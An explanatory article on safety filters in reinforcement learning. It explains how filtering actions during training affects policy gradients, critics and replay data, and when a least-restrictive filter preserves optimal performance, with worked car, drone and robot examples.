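# How safety filters affect the learning algorithms they wrap, and what interventions during training cost

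## How an agent learns behind a safety filter

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine or simulation it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes, lets safe actions through and changes those that could lead to a failure such as a crash. In many current systems the controller is a neural network that learns by trial and error, and some researchers switch the filter on while the network is still learning. The network then learns partly from actions it did not choose. Researchers disagree about whether this slows the learning, worsens the result or helps, and the effect depends largely on how the filter and the learning algorithm work together.

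### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by repeated trial and error. At each step, it observes a state s, such as a car's speed and its distance from a wall ahead, and takes an action a, such as an acceleration. The environment then moves to a next state s' and returns a reward r, a number the designer chose to measure progress at the task. The agent picks its action in each state using a rule called the policy, which is usually a neural network. During training, the policy normally includes some randomness so that the agent tries variations. This set-up is called a Markov decision process.

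The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. A car rewarded for approaching the wall gains a little by speeding up, but if it crashes, it loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The return includes both the gain and the loss.

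Each turn of the loop leaves a record of state, action, next state and reward. Most algorithms for continuous control use these records to train two networks. One is the policy. The other is the critic, a learned estimate of the return that follows a state or an action. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write the general form of the policy update as an average, over the states the agent visits, of a product of two slopes:

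∇θ J = average of [ ∇θ π(s) · ∇a C(s, a) ]

Here J is the expected return, π the policy, θ its weights and C the critic. The right-hand slope gives the direction of change in the action that raises the critic's estimate. The left-hand slope gives the change in the weights that moves the action in that direction. If the critic's estimate is slightly higher for slightly harder braking at ten metres, the weights shift until the policy brakes slightly harder at that distance.

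On-policy algorithms learn only from data produced by the current policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual example, runs the policy for a while, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate, then discards the data and collects more. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from data produced by an older version of the policy or by a different controller. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common example, stores old records in a replay buffer and reuses them many times. A single system can combine both approaches. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot's task policy with PPO on fresh data, while the network that estimates danger learns off-policy from a large buffer. The buffer keeps records of early accidents and near-accidents, which the policy might stop producing as it improves.

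### The filter in the loop

In state s, the policy proposes an action a, and the filter f executes f(s, a). If a is safe, f(s, a) = a. Otherwise the filter intervenes and executes a different action. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which this happens. The environment receives only the executed action, so the reward is r(s, f(s, a)), and the next state also depends on f(s, a).

Suppose the policy proposes full throttle close to a wall and the filter brakes instead. The agent chose throttle but receives the reward and next state that result from braking. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this by counting the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered environment, the car's throttle works as a brake near walls, and the agent has to learn to drive that car.

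*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides a filter into a monitor that checks the agent's proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that decides which action to execute. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts intervention schemes into replacement, which substitutes another safe action, projection, which moves the proposed action to the nearest safe one, and masking, which offers the policy only safe actions.

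### Safe states and safe actions

The safe set contains only the states from which the agent can still avoid failure for all future time. It therefore excludes some states in which no failure has occurred yet. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) works out the safe set for a car that can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² in front of a wall. A car moving at speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the safe set consists of all states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/10. At 6 m/s the limit is 3.6 metres, so a car moving at that speed 3 metres from the wall has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing.

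The safe action set contains the actions that keep the agent inside the safe set from its present state. It shrinks as the wall comes closer. If the controller chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second, the same arithmetic gives these sets for a car at 6 m/s:

| Distance to wall | Accelerations that keep the car in the safe set |
|---|---|
| 8 m | anything from −5 to +5 m/s² |
| 4 m | from −5 to about −1.6 m/s² |
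| 3.6 m | −5 m/s² only |
| 3 m | none |

A least-restrictive filter intervenes only when the proposed action would take the agent out of the largest possible safe set. For most real systems nobody can compute that set, so engineers use a smaller one. Small safe sets are easy to find but can be too restrictive to be useful. For example, as Hsu and colleagues observe, a robot that never moves will never bump into anything. In the provably safe methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey, the safety check may wrongly reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one.

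### How a filter tells safe from unsafe

Reachability analysis is a method for computing the largest safe set. It treats safety as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance, and assigns each state a value V, the largest margin from failure that the controller can guarantee to maintain from there on. V(s) is the smaller of the margin now and the best margin the controller can guarantee from the next state. A computer applies this rule backwards in time until the values stop changing, and the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. For the car, V is the distance minus v²/10. The method is exact up to numerical error, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Beyond that, researchers train a neural network to approximate V and lose the guarantee. Oh and colleagues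 did so for simulated driving tasks with more than 40 observed variables, and their filter let some violations through.

Control barrier functions slow the approach to danger gradually. The engineer supplies a function h that is zero on the boundary of a safe set and positive inside it, and the filter limits how fast h may fall: dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The limit tightens as the system nears the boundary, where h may not fall at all. The filter executes the action closest to the agent's proposal that meets this condition. Hess and colleagues tested this on a car that starts 8 metres from a wall at 6 m/s under a controller that never brakes. A filter that switches to full braking at the edge of the largest safe set starts braking 3.6 metres from the wall. The barrier filter, with α(h) = 2h, begins to brake gently at about 6.6 metres. The ride is smoother,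 but the filter overrides actions that were still harmless. Finding a valid h for a complicated machine is often hard, and no general method exists.

At every step, a predictive filter searches for a safe plan. The plan must begin with an action as close as possible to the proposed one, stay within all the limits along the way and end, within a fixed horizon, in a state that the engineer already knows to be safe. For the car, Hess and colleagues set that final state as standing still in front of the wall and the horizon as 30 steps of 0.05 seconds. The car can slow by at most 7.5 m/s in those 1.5 seconds, so the filter finds no plan for a faster car, even one a kilometre from the wall. Below that speed, it behaves much like the least-restrictive filter. A longer horizon removes the restriction but makes the optimisation problem at every step larger.

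A backup filter needs only a simulator and a fixed controller that can bring the system to safety. In the basic version, model predictive shielding, the filter simulates one step of the proposed action, followed by the backup controller. If the system is a car, the filter allows the action when the simulated car stops in time. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, and the previous step's check has already shown that it will succeed. Oh and colleagues built such a filter around a learned backup controller and recorded no violations during training.

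A poor backup makes the filter intervene more than it needs to. If the backup braked at half strength, the filter would have to intervene at 7.2 metres instead of 3.6. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out a subtler weakness, which is that the filter checks whether the backup would be safe but ignores what the policy would have done next. It can therefore interrupt a policy halfway through a sound swerve and hand control to a backup that can only brake. The review also covers a method called gatekeeper, which tries many possible moments for the switch. Gatekeeper leaves the policy in control wherever model predictive shielding would, and can do so in other states too.

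### One arrangement, several names

These ideas developed in separate research communities, and Hsu and colleagues complain that methods are reinvented under similar names. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) wrote *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* for aerospace engineers, who use the term "run time assurance", and the subtitle introduces it as safety filtering. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses "safeguarding". "Shielding" is common where the safety rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen.

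Oh and colleagues distinguish shields from filters because engineers build shields on a simplified model with finitely many states and filters on the original, often continuous, system. Others use "shield" more loosely. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), for example, counts backup controllers and reachability analysis as "shielded training" too. In each case, the learning algorithm proposes an action, and another component may intervene before an action is executed.

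### Why filter during training

Some training has to happen on real hardware, where errors have real consequences. This is one reason to use the filter during training, even though it would be simpler to train the policy alone in a simulator and add the filter at the end. With methods that only penalise violations, the agent has to commit some before it can learn to avoid them.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used PPO to teach a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. Without a filter or any penalty, the drone broke its limits on 82.8% of training steps, partly because the reference path itself ran slightly outside the permitted region. With a predictive filter, a penalty for corrections and safe starting positions, it broke them on 0.22% of steps. These remaining violations came from limits the researchers had deliberately softened.

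The other reason is that a policy should learn in the system it will run in. A policy trained without the filter may repeatedly choose actions that approach the safety boundary, only for the filter to correct them, an oscillation known as chattering. In the same experiment, the drone policy trained without the filter earned a return of 222 out of a possible 250 when it flew without the filter and 200 when it flew with it. The best policy trained with the filter earned 214 with the filter on. The advantage is modest, given a spread of 14 to 17 points, and it shrinks to about 2% against a policy trained without the filter but with a well-chosen penalty for violations.

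According to Zhang and colleagues, such a gap should arise because the usual filter makes the smallest possible change to the present action and ignores the long-run return, so the policy has to do any planning around the filter's interventions. For the same reason, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses one filter throughout training and deployment, so that the robot's policy learns tactics that avoid needless overrides.

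### The disagreement about learning

Oh and colleagues write that hard safety constraints are commonly understood to interfere with learning and limit what the policy can achieve, and they cite four papers from 2019 to 2023 for that view. Cao and colleagues explain that when a filter switches to a fixed fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention and converges more slowly.

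Other experiments point the opposite way. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that drone policies trained with filtered actions and safe starting positions passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions than standard training. The filter doesn't explain all of this gain, because safe starting positions also improved convergence considerably. But with all their modifications switched on, each simulated step took about five times as long to compute, so the unfiltered run may well have finished sooner. On a physical robot, where interactions are harder to collect, needing fewer of them could matter more than the extra computing time.

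Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car with SAC on two tasks. In the first, which rewarded the car for circling fast inside a square wall, their backup filter made learning markedly faster and raised the final return. Their filter based on a learned safety value did not bring the same gain. In the second task, driving to a fixed goal past some pillars, filtering had much less effect on learning speed. They suggest that the circling task leads an unfiltered agent into the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted attempts, while the route to the goal is often clear anyway.

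They also prove that a least-restrictive filter does not reduce final performance. They leave the rate of convergence to future work, so the theorem does not settle Cao and colleagues' complaint, which is largely about the speed of learning.

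## How an intervention distorts the data and the gradient

When a filter intervenes, the learning algorithm still gets a complete record, but the recorded reward and next state come from an action the policy did not propose. Depending on the filter and the algorithm, this mismatch can leave the policy with no direction in which to improve, or be harmless as long as the filter stays on.

### Action aliasing and the flat critic

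Many unsafe actions have the same nearest safe action, so a projection filter executes that one action for all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this action aliasing. For example, when the car from the earlier table is moving at 6 m/s with 4 metres to the wall, its safe accelerations run from −5 to about −1.6 m/s². Whether the policy proposes gentle braking at −1 m/s² or full throttle, the filter executes −1.6 m/s². The reward and the next state are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot learn from them that gentle braking was much closer to safe than full throttle.

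The paper states this as a lemma for actions with any number of dimensions. It assumes that the safe action set is convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe actions passes only through safe actions. Let b be a point on the boundary of the set, and call n an outward direction at b if

n · (u − b) ≤ 0 for every safe action u.

The filter then projects every unsafe action of the form b + ζn, with ζ > 0, to b. Where the boundary is smooth, the only outward direction is perpendicular to the boundary, so the aliased actions form a straight line out from b.

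A second lemma applies this to the critic. The value of proposing an action is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. All the actions on the line have the same reward and the same next state, so they have the same value:

Q(s, b + ζn) = Q(s, b) for every ζ > 0.

A perfect critic is therefore flat along the line. The policy update multiplies the critic's slope by the policy's slope, so the product is zero in this direction. In place of the action's value, PPO uses the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The advantage is also flat along the line.

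The filter preserves the gradient along the constraint boundary. Suppose a drone has two rotors and the filter caps their total thrust. When a policy's output exceeds the cap, the filter subtracts the same amount from each rotor's thrust, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The policy can therefore still learn how to divide the thrust between the rotors, but it gets no information about the excess.

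An experiment with a simulated drone shows the effect. The drone was frozen in one state, a critic was trained on random actions, and a deterministic policy took 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With the filter, it never entered the safe set, and its final action was not the best one even after projection.

They repeated this with a navigation task in which an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal. The robot does best by passing the obstacle as closely as it is allowed to, so the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set. The policy again ended up outside the safe set, but straight out from the best safe action, so the filter would correct it to that action. While the filter is on, then, a flat critic reduces the agent's reward mainly when the best safe action lies inside the safe set rather than on its boundary.

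### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that an action u can be any real number, that the filter projects everything above 1 to 1, and that the reward is −(u − 0.5)² for the executed action. Each episode lasts one step, so a perfect critic simply equals the reward. The best action is 0.5, which is safe. As a function of the proposed action, the reward is

R(u) = −(u − 0.5)² if u ≤ 1, and −0.25 if u > 1.

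If a deterministic policy proposes 2, the slope of the reward without the filter is −2 × (2 − 0.5) = −3, which pushes the policy strongly towards smaller actions. With the filter, proposals of 1.9, 2 and 2.1 all earn −0.25, so the slope is zero and the policy stays at 2, although it could earn 0 by proposing 0.5.

Now let the policy draw its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The gradient with respect to the mean is the average slope of R over all the proposals. Without the filter this is again −3. With it, only proposals below 1 contribute. Since 1 is two standard deviations below the mean, they make up 2.3% of the total. Their average is 0.81, where the slope is about −0.63, and 2.3% of −0.63 is about −0.014. The exact formula, for mean μ and standard deviation σ, is

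gradient = −2 × [(μ − 0.5)·Φ(z) − σ·φ(z)], with z = (1 − μ)/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. At z = −2 this gives −2 × (1.5 × 0.02275 − 0.5 × 0.05399) = −0.01426. The gradient still points the right way, but it is about 210 times smaller than without the filter.

The filter also makes the gradient harder to estimate from samples. The simplest estimator multiplies each reward by (u − μ)/σ² and averages the results. All proposals above 1 earn the same reward, yet each contributes a different number to the average, and these differences only add noise. Bringing the typical error down to the size of the gradient takes about 6 samples without the filter and about 1,100 with it.

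Most of that noise is avoidable. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) studies actions clipped to a motor's limits, which amounts to a projection filter on each dimension of the action. Its estimator gives all proposals beyond a limit the same contribution, calculated from the total probability of exceeding that limit. The paper proves that this leaves the average estimate unchanged and never raises the variance. In the example, it reduces the number of samples needed from 1,100 to about 50. Subtracting a baseline of −0.25 from every reward, roughly what PPO does with its critic, is enough alone to reduce the number to about 70. Neither method makes the gradient itself larger than 0.014.

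Fujita and Maeda tested the estimator on ten simulated control tasks. On a humanoid trained with PPO for 10 million steps, it raised the average return over the whole run from 3,107 to 3,650. On several simpler tasks, it made no clear difference. They also tested it on a one-step problem much like the example. The gain there was larger when the policy started with more noise or further from the best action, and it nearly vanished when proposals rarely went out of bounds.

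### When a fallback controller takes over

If a filter projects an unsafe action onto the boundary of the safe set, the executed action still varies with the proposal in directions along the boundary. With a fixed fallback controller, it doesn't depend on the unsafe proposal at all. Every unsafe proposal in a given state then leads to the same executed action, so a perfect critic assigns them all the same value, and its gradient with respect to the proposed action is zero throughout the unsafe region.

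Cao and colleagues explain that if the algorithm treats the executed action as the policy's output, the gradient is zero at every intervention, because a small change in the policy's weights does not change the fallback action. If the algorithm counts the filter as part of the environment, the gradient formula keeps its usual form, but the critic has to learn from records in which very different proposals have identical outcomes. They also describe a problem at the boundary, where two nearly equal proposals can lead to very different actions because only one triggers the fallback. They expect these jumps to make gradient estimates noisier and to bias the critic.

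A jump can also carry information, however. If the filter in the example instead executes −1 whenever the proposal exceeds 1, unsafe proposals earn −2.25. A deterministic policy at 2 still gets no gradient from a perfect critic, but the gradient for the normal distribution with mean 2 becomes −0.23, about 16 times stronger than with projection. Lowering the mean slightly replaces some low-reward fallbacks with safe actions, and an algorithm such as PPO can detect this because it compares the outcomes of sampled actions.

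If the fallback action is 0.5, the effect reverses. Every unsafe proposal then earns the maximum reward of 0, and the gradient becomes +0.013, which pushes the policy further from the safe set. The agent loses no reward from this while the filter is on. But the policy is learning to trigger the filter and rely on the fallback action, so a good fallback controller can make the policy more dependent on the filter.

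### Piling up at the boundary

In the original example, 97.7% of the executed actions are exactly 1, and the rest are spread below it. The best action is 0.5, but only about one proposal in 740 falls at or below that value. The critic therefore gets a lot of data about one mediocre action and almost none about the good ones.

Krasowski and colleagues compare how the three intervention schemes reshape the distribution of actions. Projection creates spikes on the boundary of the safe set, and replacement by a fallback controller creates a spike on the fallback action. Replacement by a random safe action creates no spike, because it raises the probability of all safe actions equally. However, it adds exploration whether or not the agent still needs it. Their version of masking keeps the shape of the distribution by rescaling the policy's whole range of actions to fit the safe set. They warn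 that under projection and replacement, the mismatch between the policy's actions and the executed ones may cause problems for on-policy algorithms, which assume that the data come from the current policy.

The spikes also cause trouble for policy gradient methods with random policies, because these methods need the slope of the logarithm of an action's probability density, and a spike has no ordinary density. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) gives a simple solution, which is to calculate the slope from the density of the proposed action, which is well behaved, and multiply it by the advantage of the executed action.

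To prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased, Gros and colleagues replace the projection with a smooth approximation that never sends two proposals to the same action. They derive the gradient for that case, then take the limit as the approximation approaches the projection. The proof assumes some regularity in the constraints. So when a random policy's proposals pile up on the same action, the gradient doesn't have to be biased, though it can still be small and noisy, as in the example. For a deterministic policy, they show that an update is generally biased if it combines the executed action's value with the unfiltered policy's slope, and that correcting the bias requires differentiating through the filter.

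The pile-up of actions at the limit helps in some tasks. If the best action is the limit itself, such as full thrust, a policy with a normal distribution only has to move its mean past the limit, because clipping replaces every sample beyond the limit with the limit. Fujita and Maeda point out that a distribution confined to the permitted range would have to become almost deterministic to choose the limit as often.

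### Outcomes that never happen

A filter that works prevents crashes, so the data contain none. They may also contain few of the states just before a crash. The agent then has no examples from which to learn why the filter overrides an action.

The effect of an intervention depends on whether the training data record the proposed action or the executed one. A critic that learns from proposed actions will assign full throttle near a wall the same value as the braking that replaced it. If the critic learns only from executed actions, it has no data on unsafe ones and must extrapolate their values. Gros and colleagues note that such a critic may assign its highest value to an action outside the safe set. If the algorithm picks that action and the filter projects it onto the safe set, the result is generally not the best safe action, even if the critic's estimates are correct throughout the safe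 set.

An example with two-dimensional actions shows why. Suppose the critic's estimate is −(a² + b² + 1.6ab), where a = u₁ − 2 and b = u₂ − 2, and the filter requires u₁ ≤ 1. The estimate is highest at (2, 2), which the filter projects to (1, 2), where the value is −1. But the safe action (1, 2.8) has a higher value, −0.36. The filter picks the nearest safe action regardless of value, so it leaves u₂ unchanged. Gros and colleagues recommend maximizing the estimate over safe actions only.

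The effect of the missing data is clearest when the filter is removed. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a barrier filter corrected their actions, then switched the filter off. The policy trained with SAC still reached every goal but collided in 98.3% of episodes.

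They blame two things. The critic overvalues unsafe proposals whose consequences the filter had prevented, and near-collision states are missing from the replay buffer. To separate the two, they trained other versions and tested them without the filter, both in the original setting and with 16 robots:

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
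|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC plus lessons at artificial near-collision states | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning plus the same lessons | 0% | 7.0% |

The lessons trained the policy to copy the filter's output in made-up dangerous states, so no robot had to enter them. The drop from 98.3% to 8.0% suggests that overvalued proposals caused most of the collisions among three robots. But SAC and implicit Q-learning differ in more than the action they evaluate, and the lessons alone stopped SAC's collisions in the original setting. The states missing from the data seem to matter more with 16 robots, because three robots behind a filter never produce a crowded near-collision.

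This doesn't mean the policies were bad with the filter on. In the filtered environment, a critic that rates throttle near a wall as highly as braking is correct. The gap in the data matters if someone later removes or loosens the filter, or if another network has to learn about danger from the same data.

Zhang and colleagues had to deal with the latter case because their filter is a learned network. They kept old accidents in the buffer, and they also let the backup policy control the robot on some runs so that the network that estimates danger would also train on the backup's actions. They excluded these runs from the PPO update. Their approach relies on accidents early in training, while the filter is still poor, because a filter that worked perfectly from the first step would never supply those records.

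The absence of crashes can also help, as it seems to have done in Oh and colleagues' circling task.

### Credit for the wrong action

Suppose the filter replaces throttle with braking and the car stops safely. If the record contains the proposed action, the critic raises its estimate for throttle, although braking produced the outcome. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a critic trained this way assigns outcomes to actions that were never applied, and recommends training it on the executed action. The error is most serious for algorithms like SAC, which adjust the policy towards proposals the critic rates highly. According to Gadipudi and colleagues, this is how SAC comes to prefer unsafe proposals.

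Zhang and colleagues nevertheless deliberately credit the proposed action. Their PPO update combines the probability of that action with the return from the filtered run, and the proof by Gros and colleagues supports this for random policies.

The two positions are compatible because the critics estimate different things. A critic that learns from proposed actions estimates what will happen if the policy proposes accelerating in a given state with the filter in place, while one that learns from executed actions estimates what will happen if the car accelerates. Which action to record depends partly on the plan for deployment, because an agent that will always have the filter can do well with the first estimate, but an agent that will lose it needs the second.

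Crediting the proposal also ties each record to the filter in use at the time. If engineers loosen the filter halfway through training, a replay buffer full of old proposals describes how the environment behaved under the old filter. Records of the executed action remain accurate when the filter changes. PPO mostly avoids the problem because it discards its data after each update, and Zhang and colleagues also hold their filter fixed while the policy updates.

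### Why the harm is often smaller in practice

The lemma about the flat critic assumes a perfect critic, but no trained network is perfect. In the example, the reward falls as u rises from 0.5 to 1 and is constant after that. A smooth network fitted to this curve will tend to round off the corner, which leaves some downward slope just beyond 1. The policy can follow that slope back to the safe set. Far beyond the boundary, any slope comes from fitting error and could point either way.

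The experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* fit this explanation. They treated the filter as part of the environment and used TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, which should be especially vulnerable to a flat critic. TD3 had no convergence problems on any of the four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, managing a building's energy use, and navigating around obstacles.

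Exploration noise is the other protection. A random policy that mostly proposes unsafe actions will sometimes propose a safe one, and those samples carry information about the slope inside the safe set. The one-dimensional example, with the mean still at 2, shows how much depends on the amount of noise:

| Standard deviation | Safe proposals | Gradient with the filter | Gradient without |
|---|---|---|---|
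| 0 | 0% | 0 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | −0.00003 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | −0.014 | −3 |
| 0.75 | 9.1% | −0.028 | −3 |
| 1 | 15.9% | +0.008 | −3 |

More noise helps at first, but at a standard deviation of 1 the gradient changes sign. The filter limits the loss from proposals that are too high, but nothing limits the loss from those that are too low. If the noise has to stay at 1, a policy with its mean at 0.5 gets an average reward of −0.59, while one with its mean at about 2.1 gets −0.24, so the noisy policy does better by relying on the filter. An algorithm that can reduce its own noise can avoid this problem, but SAC rewards randomness, which discourages that reduction. Even at a standard deviation of 0.5, the best mean is about 0.76 rather than 0.5, because the filter still limits only the loss from high proposals.

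Noise and imperfect critics don't remove the harm entirely. In the same paper's experiments with A2C, an on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy, adding a correction penalty raised returns significantly on the two balancing tasks, the pendulum and the drone. It helped only slightly with energy management and made navigation slightly worse. The best action is often well inside the safe set in the balancing tasks, whereas in navigation it usually lies on the boundary. The penalty therefore helped most where aliasing should do the most harm, although a penalty also changes the task in other ways.

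### When the harm is worst

Early in training, a policy may propose actions far outside the safe set. In the example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy with a mean of 3 has a gradient of −0.00002, compared with −5 without the filter. At a mean of 1.5, the gradient is −0.075, compared with −2 without the filter. Learning is therefore much slower at first and speeds up as the policy nears the boundary. The critic is also least informed at this stage, because its data include few safe proposals other than corrected ones.

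Low noise makes this worse, because whole batches may contain no useful sample. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, 23% of batches of 64 proposals contain no safe action. A deterministic policy may also get no gradient even if the critic is accurate on the safe set. Algorithms such as TD3 add noise to the actions they try, which helps the critic learn about safe actions, but they calculate the policy update at the proposal without noise, where the critic may be flat.

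The policy loses the most information when the filter moves its action to a corner of the safe action set. Suppose an action has two parts, u₁ and u₂, and neither may exceed 1. If only u₁ is too high, the filter lowers it to 1, and the policy can still learn how to choose u₂. If both are too high, the filter executes (1, 1) whatever the policy proposed, so a perfect critic is flat in both directions. If an action has m parts and k independent constraints hold it at a corner or an edge, at most m − k directions still have a slope. A robot arm with seven joints, four of them held at their limits, would keep at most three. In the navigation example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, corners visibly affected the learned critic, but less than they affected a policy that took its gradient through the filter.

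## How permissive a filter must be to leave final performance intact

A flat critic can slow or stall learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. A filter changes the best policy only if it forbids safe actions that this policy needs. Oh and colleagues prove that a filter that forbids no safe action leaves the best safe return unchanged. Most real filters forbid some safe actions, and the resulting loss can range from zero to the whole reward.

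### The theorem

The theorem starts from a Markov decision process with a failure set F, the states that must never occur. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

Pr[the state never enters F] = 1.

Oh and colleagues call this a safety-critical Markov decision process. It is stricter than the constrained version common in safe reinforcement learning, which only requires the agent to keep an expected safety cost within a budget. A policy that crashes once in a hundred runs would meet a budget of 0.01 crashes per run, but it is unacceptable in a safety-critical process.

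Let Ω* be the largest safe set and A(s) the safe action set in state s. A filter f is least-restrictive (they call it "perfect") if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

1. f(s, a) is in A(s) for every proposal a.
2. f(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A(s).

The theorem makes three claims about training in the filtered environment:

- Safe learning: whatever the algorithm proposes, the agent stays in Ω* from the first step to the last.
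- Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
- Optimality: a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment is also, when run through the same filter, within ε of the best that any safe policy can earn.

Safe learning follows from condition 1, because every executed action leads back into Ω*. Convergence holds because filtering an unchanging environment produces another unchanging environment, and the usual proofs apply to any such environment.

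The argument for optimality compares two versions of the Bellman equation, which defines the best return V(s) from each state:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′) ].

The maximum is over only the safe actions in the safety-critical problem and over all proposals in the filtered environment, where each proposal counts as the action the filter executes. Under condition 1, the filter turns every proposal into a safe action. Under condition 2, the agent can still execute any safe action by proposing it. Both maxima therefore cover the same executed actions. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns in the two problems are equal in every state of Ω*.

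In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the filter likewise leaves the best action at u = 0.5.

The proof holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one. Full braking, the nearest safe action and a random safe action all leave the optimum unchanged, although they affect learning differently. Condition 2 is stronger than necessary for the proof. A masking scheme that rescales the policy's whole range to fit the safe set changes almost every action, but the policy can still produce every safe action by proposing some action, so the optimum stays the same.

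The same reasoning applies to a filter that uses a smaller safe set, as long as it can always keep the agent inside. The agent can then reach the best return available within that set. The extra caution therefore doesn't reduce final performance if some optimal policy never leaves the smaller set. Otherwise, the loss is the difference between the best returns in the larger and smaller sets.

### What the theorem assumes

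The filter has to know the largest safe set, which engineers can compute only for systems with a handful of variables. The set must also be non-empty, which random disturbances can prevent. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, as in models with Gaussian noise, every action carries some chance of failure and usually no state is safe with probability 1. The theorem therefore suits disturbances with a known bound. Other methods offer weaker guarantees. For example, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) requires only a high probability of staying safe over a limited number of steps.

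When some risk is allowed, there may be no single least-restrictive filter. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that the probability of failure depends on every possible course of events, but a shield observes only the one that occurs. It finds that there are generally many "saturated" shields, its term for the most permissive ones. A plausible reason is that risk the agent takes in one place leaves less for another, and shields can divide the allowed risk in different ways.

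Every episode has to start inside the safe set, but random starting positions easily fall outside it. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, failure was already unavoidable from 350 of 4,096 random starts.

The agent must also use the same filter after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* tested this with a game in which two simulated four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained policies with four methods that used no filter, then added a filter at deployment. This raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed below 54%. The policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games.

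In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter late lowered the win rate for three of the four methods. One method's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, while its safety hardly changed. The researchers attribute the results in the main game to what is in effect chattering, and that explanation probably applies here too.

The same paper extends the theorem to two players. If both have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The result doesn't cover an opponent willing to play unsafely, and the effect of imperfect filters is still an open question. The learned filter in the experiments was imperfect, since the robot trained with it still broke a rule in 10% of games.

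Finally, the learning algorithm has to converge. Simple methods such as tabular Q-learning provably do. Tabular Q-learning stores a separate value for every action in every state and tries them all repeatedly. It compares these values instead of following a slope, so a flat critic doesn't stop it from learning. Deep reinforcement learning generally has no such guarantee. The deterministic policy stuck at u = 2 in the earlier example doesn't contradict the theorem, because its algorithm wasn't guaranteed to converge to the optimum.

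Zhang and colleagues add that the network must be able to represent the optimal policy. In the same example, the policy forced to keep a standard deviation of 1 does not meet this condition.

Even when every assumption holds, a filter could make learning a thousand times slower without contradicting the theorem.

### What too much caution costs

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide has to pass through a corridor 1.0 metre wide. If it drives down the middle, it has 0.2 metres of clearance on each side. A filter that enforces a margin of 0.25 metres requires a corridor at least 1.1 metres wide, so it stops the robot from passing through this one.

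The robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal, 10 steps away through the corridor or 30 steps away by a detour. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

The filter removes almost two thirds of the value, and training cannot recover it because no proposed action leads through the corridor. The loss jumps from zero at a margin of 0.19 metres to its full size at 0.21 metres, and is no larger at 0.25 metres. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value would fall only from 0.90 to 0.74. If there were no detour, it would fall to zero.

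The margin is excessive only if the robot can drive down the corridor safely. If its position estimate can be wrong by 0.25 metres, the corridor lies outside the largest safe set and the detour is the best safe route. The theorem guarantees the return of the best safe policy, which may be well below that of a policy that risks a crash.

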